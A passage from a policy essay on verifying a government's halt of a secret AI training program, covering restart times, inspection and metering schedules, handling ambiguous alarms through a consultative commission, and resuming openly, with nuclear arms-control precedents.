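A state can do most of these jobs at the same time, so the slowest one determines how long a restart takes. For example, if reconnecting the network takes a month, spending three weeks recalling 50 engineers doesn't delay the restart.

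Saved model parameters and code survive everything in the table. The program can destroy every chip and dismiss every researcher and still have its best model ready to run on new machines. An unfinished model survives too. If the program stopped training the trillion-parameter model at 80 percent, one site could finish the run in a week, compared with five weeks for the whole run. A rival should therefore ask whether the program stopped mid-run, as well as what happened to the chips.

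*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a halted program could restart very quickly, even with limited computing power, if existing systems can automate AI research. It suggests that countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, but says the deletion looks difficult to verify.

### Inspections every 28 days

Suppose the three example sites keep their 300,000 H100-equivalents idle but ready, and inspectors come every 28 days. If the state starts training as soon as they leave, it can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP before the next visit, enough to train the trillion-parameter model twice. It could also train the model once in 12 days and leave the chips idle for the remaining 16. A sealed electricity meter would expose the run at the next visit, and the rival could then impose a penalty, but it would be too late to prevent the model from being trained.

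The next table compares this arrangement with others. The last column assumes that the rival needs 14 days after detecting a restart to confirm it, decide what to do and make the state stop.

| Arrangement at the three sites | FLOP before the rival knows | FLOP before the rival can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips, a visit every 28 days | 2.9 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Idle chips, a visit every 7 days | 7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
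| Idle chips, a meter result every day | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Chips off, 3 days to start, seals that report every day | None | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Network equipment removed, 30 days to refit, a visit every 28 days | None | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Network equipment removed, 30 days to refit, cameras checked every day | None | None |

Continuous metering cuts the training that can happen before an alarm by a factor of 28, but this helps little if the rival then spends two weeks deciding what to do. Removing the network equipment also helps little if inspectors visit only once a month, since they might arrive two days before the refit is complete. Only the last arrangement, which combines a slow restart with fast detection, leaves the rival enough time to respond.

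The compute limit a state promises also affects whether visits are enough to verify it. At full speed the three sites would need 96 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so monthly visits could catch such a run well before it finished. They would need only 2.3 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, and no schedule of visits could give timely warning of that if the chips were idle but ready to run. A state that promises the lower limit therefore has to switch off its chips, disconnect them, or accept measurement around the clock.

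Unpredictable visits help somewhat. If inspectors come at random, every 28 days on average, they have a 34 percent chance of arriving during a 12-day run. With an average of one visit a week, the chance is 81 percent. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times faster raises their cost by about the same factor. They also point out that saving a few hours may be worth little when governments take days to discuss a result. After the first few improvements in detection, agreeing in advance on how to respond to an alarm may be cheaper than improving detection further.

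#### Why the schedule has to tighten

A schedule that gives enough warning in the first month may not do so later. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country whose AI program is six months behind the leader's when both pause. If the country broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because the model assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months even while training is paused. Detecting a violation after ten months would meet a standard that requires detection within a year, but if the violation began in the second year, the country would already have caught up. The figures come from an invented scenario, but the downward trend does not depend on the exact inputs.

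A ban on new chips would remove this cause, but better algorithms would have the same effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, after two years the three sites could match the trillion-parameter model in 31 hours instead of 12 days. The two governments should therefore review the inspection schedule at least once a year and expect to shorten it.

A state that accepts a long restart time will also be slow to respond if its rival cheats. In the paper's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 19 if the other country can restart its own program at once, until month 15 if restarting takes one month, and until month 11 if it takes two. When both sides have halted, they should aim for similar restart times. Even that may not protect an honest state from a cheat with a hidden site, where the chips are already connected.

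### A first year, as an illustration

The illustrative timetable below assumes that the government has the three example sites, has already stopped its training runs, and wants its rival to halt as well.

| When | Step and main choice | Sign that it is failing | If the rival does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Private notice: tell the rival alone, or allies too | The rival speeds up its own program or leaks the news | Continue |
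| Week 3 | Public statement: admit the program's history, or state only what is now forbidden | Officials describe the halt in different ways | Continue if the reason was safety; otherwise wait up to a month |
| Week 4 | Sealed declaration: choose which records to seal and who keeps copies | Logs are missing, or their totals do not match | Continue, since sealing reveals almost nothing |
| Weeks 5–8 | Shutdown: switch chips off, or also remove network equipment | Power use at a site does not fall as promised | Switch off, but store the network equipment nearby |
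| Month 4 | First inspection: admit the rival or a neutral country | The two sides are still arguing about access after a month | Invite the neutral country only |
| Month 6 | Partial release: choose which capacity figures and sealed months to open | The rival's own intelligence contradicts the figures | Release only what the rival probably knows already |
| Months 7–12 | Reciprocal steps: ask for matching inspections or a matching shutdown | The rival accepts information but gives none | Make no further concessions and set a date to review the halt |

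The early steps are easy to take or to reverse, and the later ones give away more. The sealed declaration comes before the shutdown so that nobody wipes a disk or loses a log while switching off the machines. Starting modestly also makes sense because the newer tools for checking AI work are still pilots, according to Amodo. The first inspection would therefore rely mainly on chip counts, seals, cameras and meters. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

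If the rival does not respond, whether to continue the halt depends on why the program stopped. A government that stopped because it could not control its systems should stay stopped whatever its rival does, though it need not keep releasing information. If it stopped as part of a bargain, its lead limits how long it can wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates 12 months for a similar lead, because it assumes that the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and slows down as the gap closes. If the follower relies only on its own research, the paper's estimate is also six months. That shorter estimate seems the safer guide for a secret program, whose methods should leak less than a company's. A government that stopped as part of a bargain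 would therefore have to decide around month 6, before the partial release, whether its rival was going to reciprocate.

A new leader should repeat the public statement soon after taking office. If the new government says nothing for several weeks, the rival's inspectors could reasonably ask for an extra visit.

### When an alarm is ambiguous

Over a long halt, some alarms are almost certain to be false. The power detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation would raise about one false alarm a year across the three sites. If the rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a restart each year, then over 100 such years it would expect about 110 false alarms and at most five real restarts, so a single alarm is very probably false. Alarms at one site on two consecutive days would be far more serious, unless the meter had broken.

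The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission for such questions in December 1972, seven months after signing their first limits on nuclear weapons. It usually met twice a year in Geneva, and its discussions stayed private unless both sides agreed to publish them. Each government could raise a suspicion there without accusing the other in public. In 1973 the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control centers, and American intelligence later agreed. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid American silos during construction, and the United States eventually cut the shelters' size by about half.

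The commission had no power to settle a dispute if one side kept lying. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. The delay did limited military harm because the radar was still unfinished. If an AI commission spent even two weeks discussing an alarm, the three sites could complete a large training run in that time.

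An AI commission would therefore need deadlines. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in rising order of severity:

- asking for an explanation
- investigating the suspect site or staff more closely
- using more intrusive checks than the rules normally allow
- switching off some or all of the state's AI computers while the investigation continues
- imposing part of a penalty, so that a state cannot build a serious violation out of many doubtful ones

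If a site has idle or working chips, a short shutdown should probably start when the explanation is requested. It stops any forbidden run while the experts talk. Cutting power to one site for three days after each false alarm would take up only about 0.3 percent of the three sites' running time. If the site also does urgent intelligence work, the state could move that work to another declared site for a few days.

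Suppose instead that a whistleblower reports a fourth site. That site has no agreed switch to turn off, so the state could promise to let inspectors into any named building within, say, 72 hours, which is too little time to remove 10,000 chips without leaving traces. The commission would need members with access to the secret program. It should also keep a written record of each alarm and its explanation, so that a government can later check whether the same excuse has come up six times.

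The rival's threatened response must also be believable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country answers a violation by restarting its own program. But when the paper assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from development at full speed, the leader would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less risky. A smaller response, such as cutting power to a site or seizing chips held in escrow, is easier to believe because it does not endanger the country carrying it out.

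### Ending the halt

A halt may end because safety research has succeeded, the rival has cheated, or the agreed period is over. If a state resumes openly and on the terms it promised, its next promise should be easier to believe than if it had restarted in secret.

France's return to nuclear testing in 1995 is a useful model for ending a halt. In June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end a three-year halt, carry out up to eight tests between September and the following May, and then sign a permanent ban. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September and then dismantled its Pacific test site. The tests set off protests around the world and other governments disliked the decision, but they had no reason to say that France had deceived them. By contrast, the Soviet Union's secret preparations for its 1961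 tests gave the United States reason to doubt any later halt that nobody could inspect.

A government resuming an AI program could be just as specific. It might say that one site will begin training on March 1, that no run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and that the other two sites will stay switched off. It should explain why it is resuming and say which of its original claims still hold. If it stopped because it could not control its systems, it should also say what has changed, ideally with test results that outside experts have checked.

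The notice has to be long enough for the rival to respond. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, the same period as in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A long notice period is of little use if the state can start training on the second day, so inspectors should stay until the period ends, and the network equipment should stay in storage until the last month. A state could give shorter notice if the commission or an agreed third party had confirmed that its rival cheated.

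A state that cancels a notice to resume scaling should have to start again from the full 12 months if it gives notice again. Otherwise it could try to count the time that had already passed, as North Korea did when leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day remained.

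A fixed end date can make cheating less attractive. If the halt ends in four months and a secret program would need eight to catch up, the cheater gains little, because the other side will be training again before then. But as the date approaches, both governments will want to order chips and recruit staff, which shortens their restart times just when each is most nervous about the other. The ban on new chips should therefore last until the final day, even if the state may reinstall its old equipment before that.

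When the halt ends, the government should unseal enough of its records for the rival to check that no forbidden training took place during it. This would give the secret program a public record of having kept a promise, which such programs normally lack.
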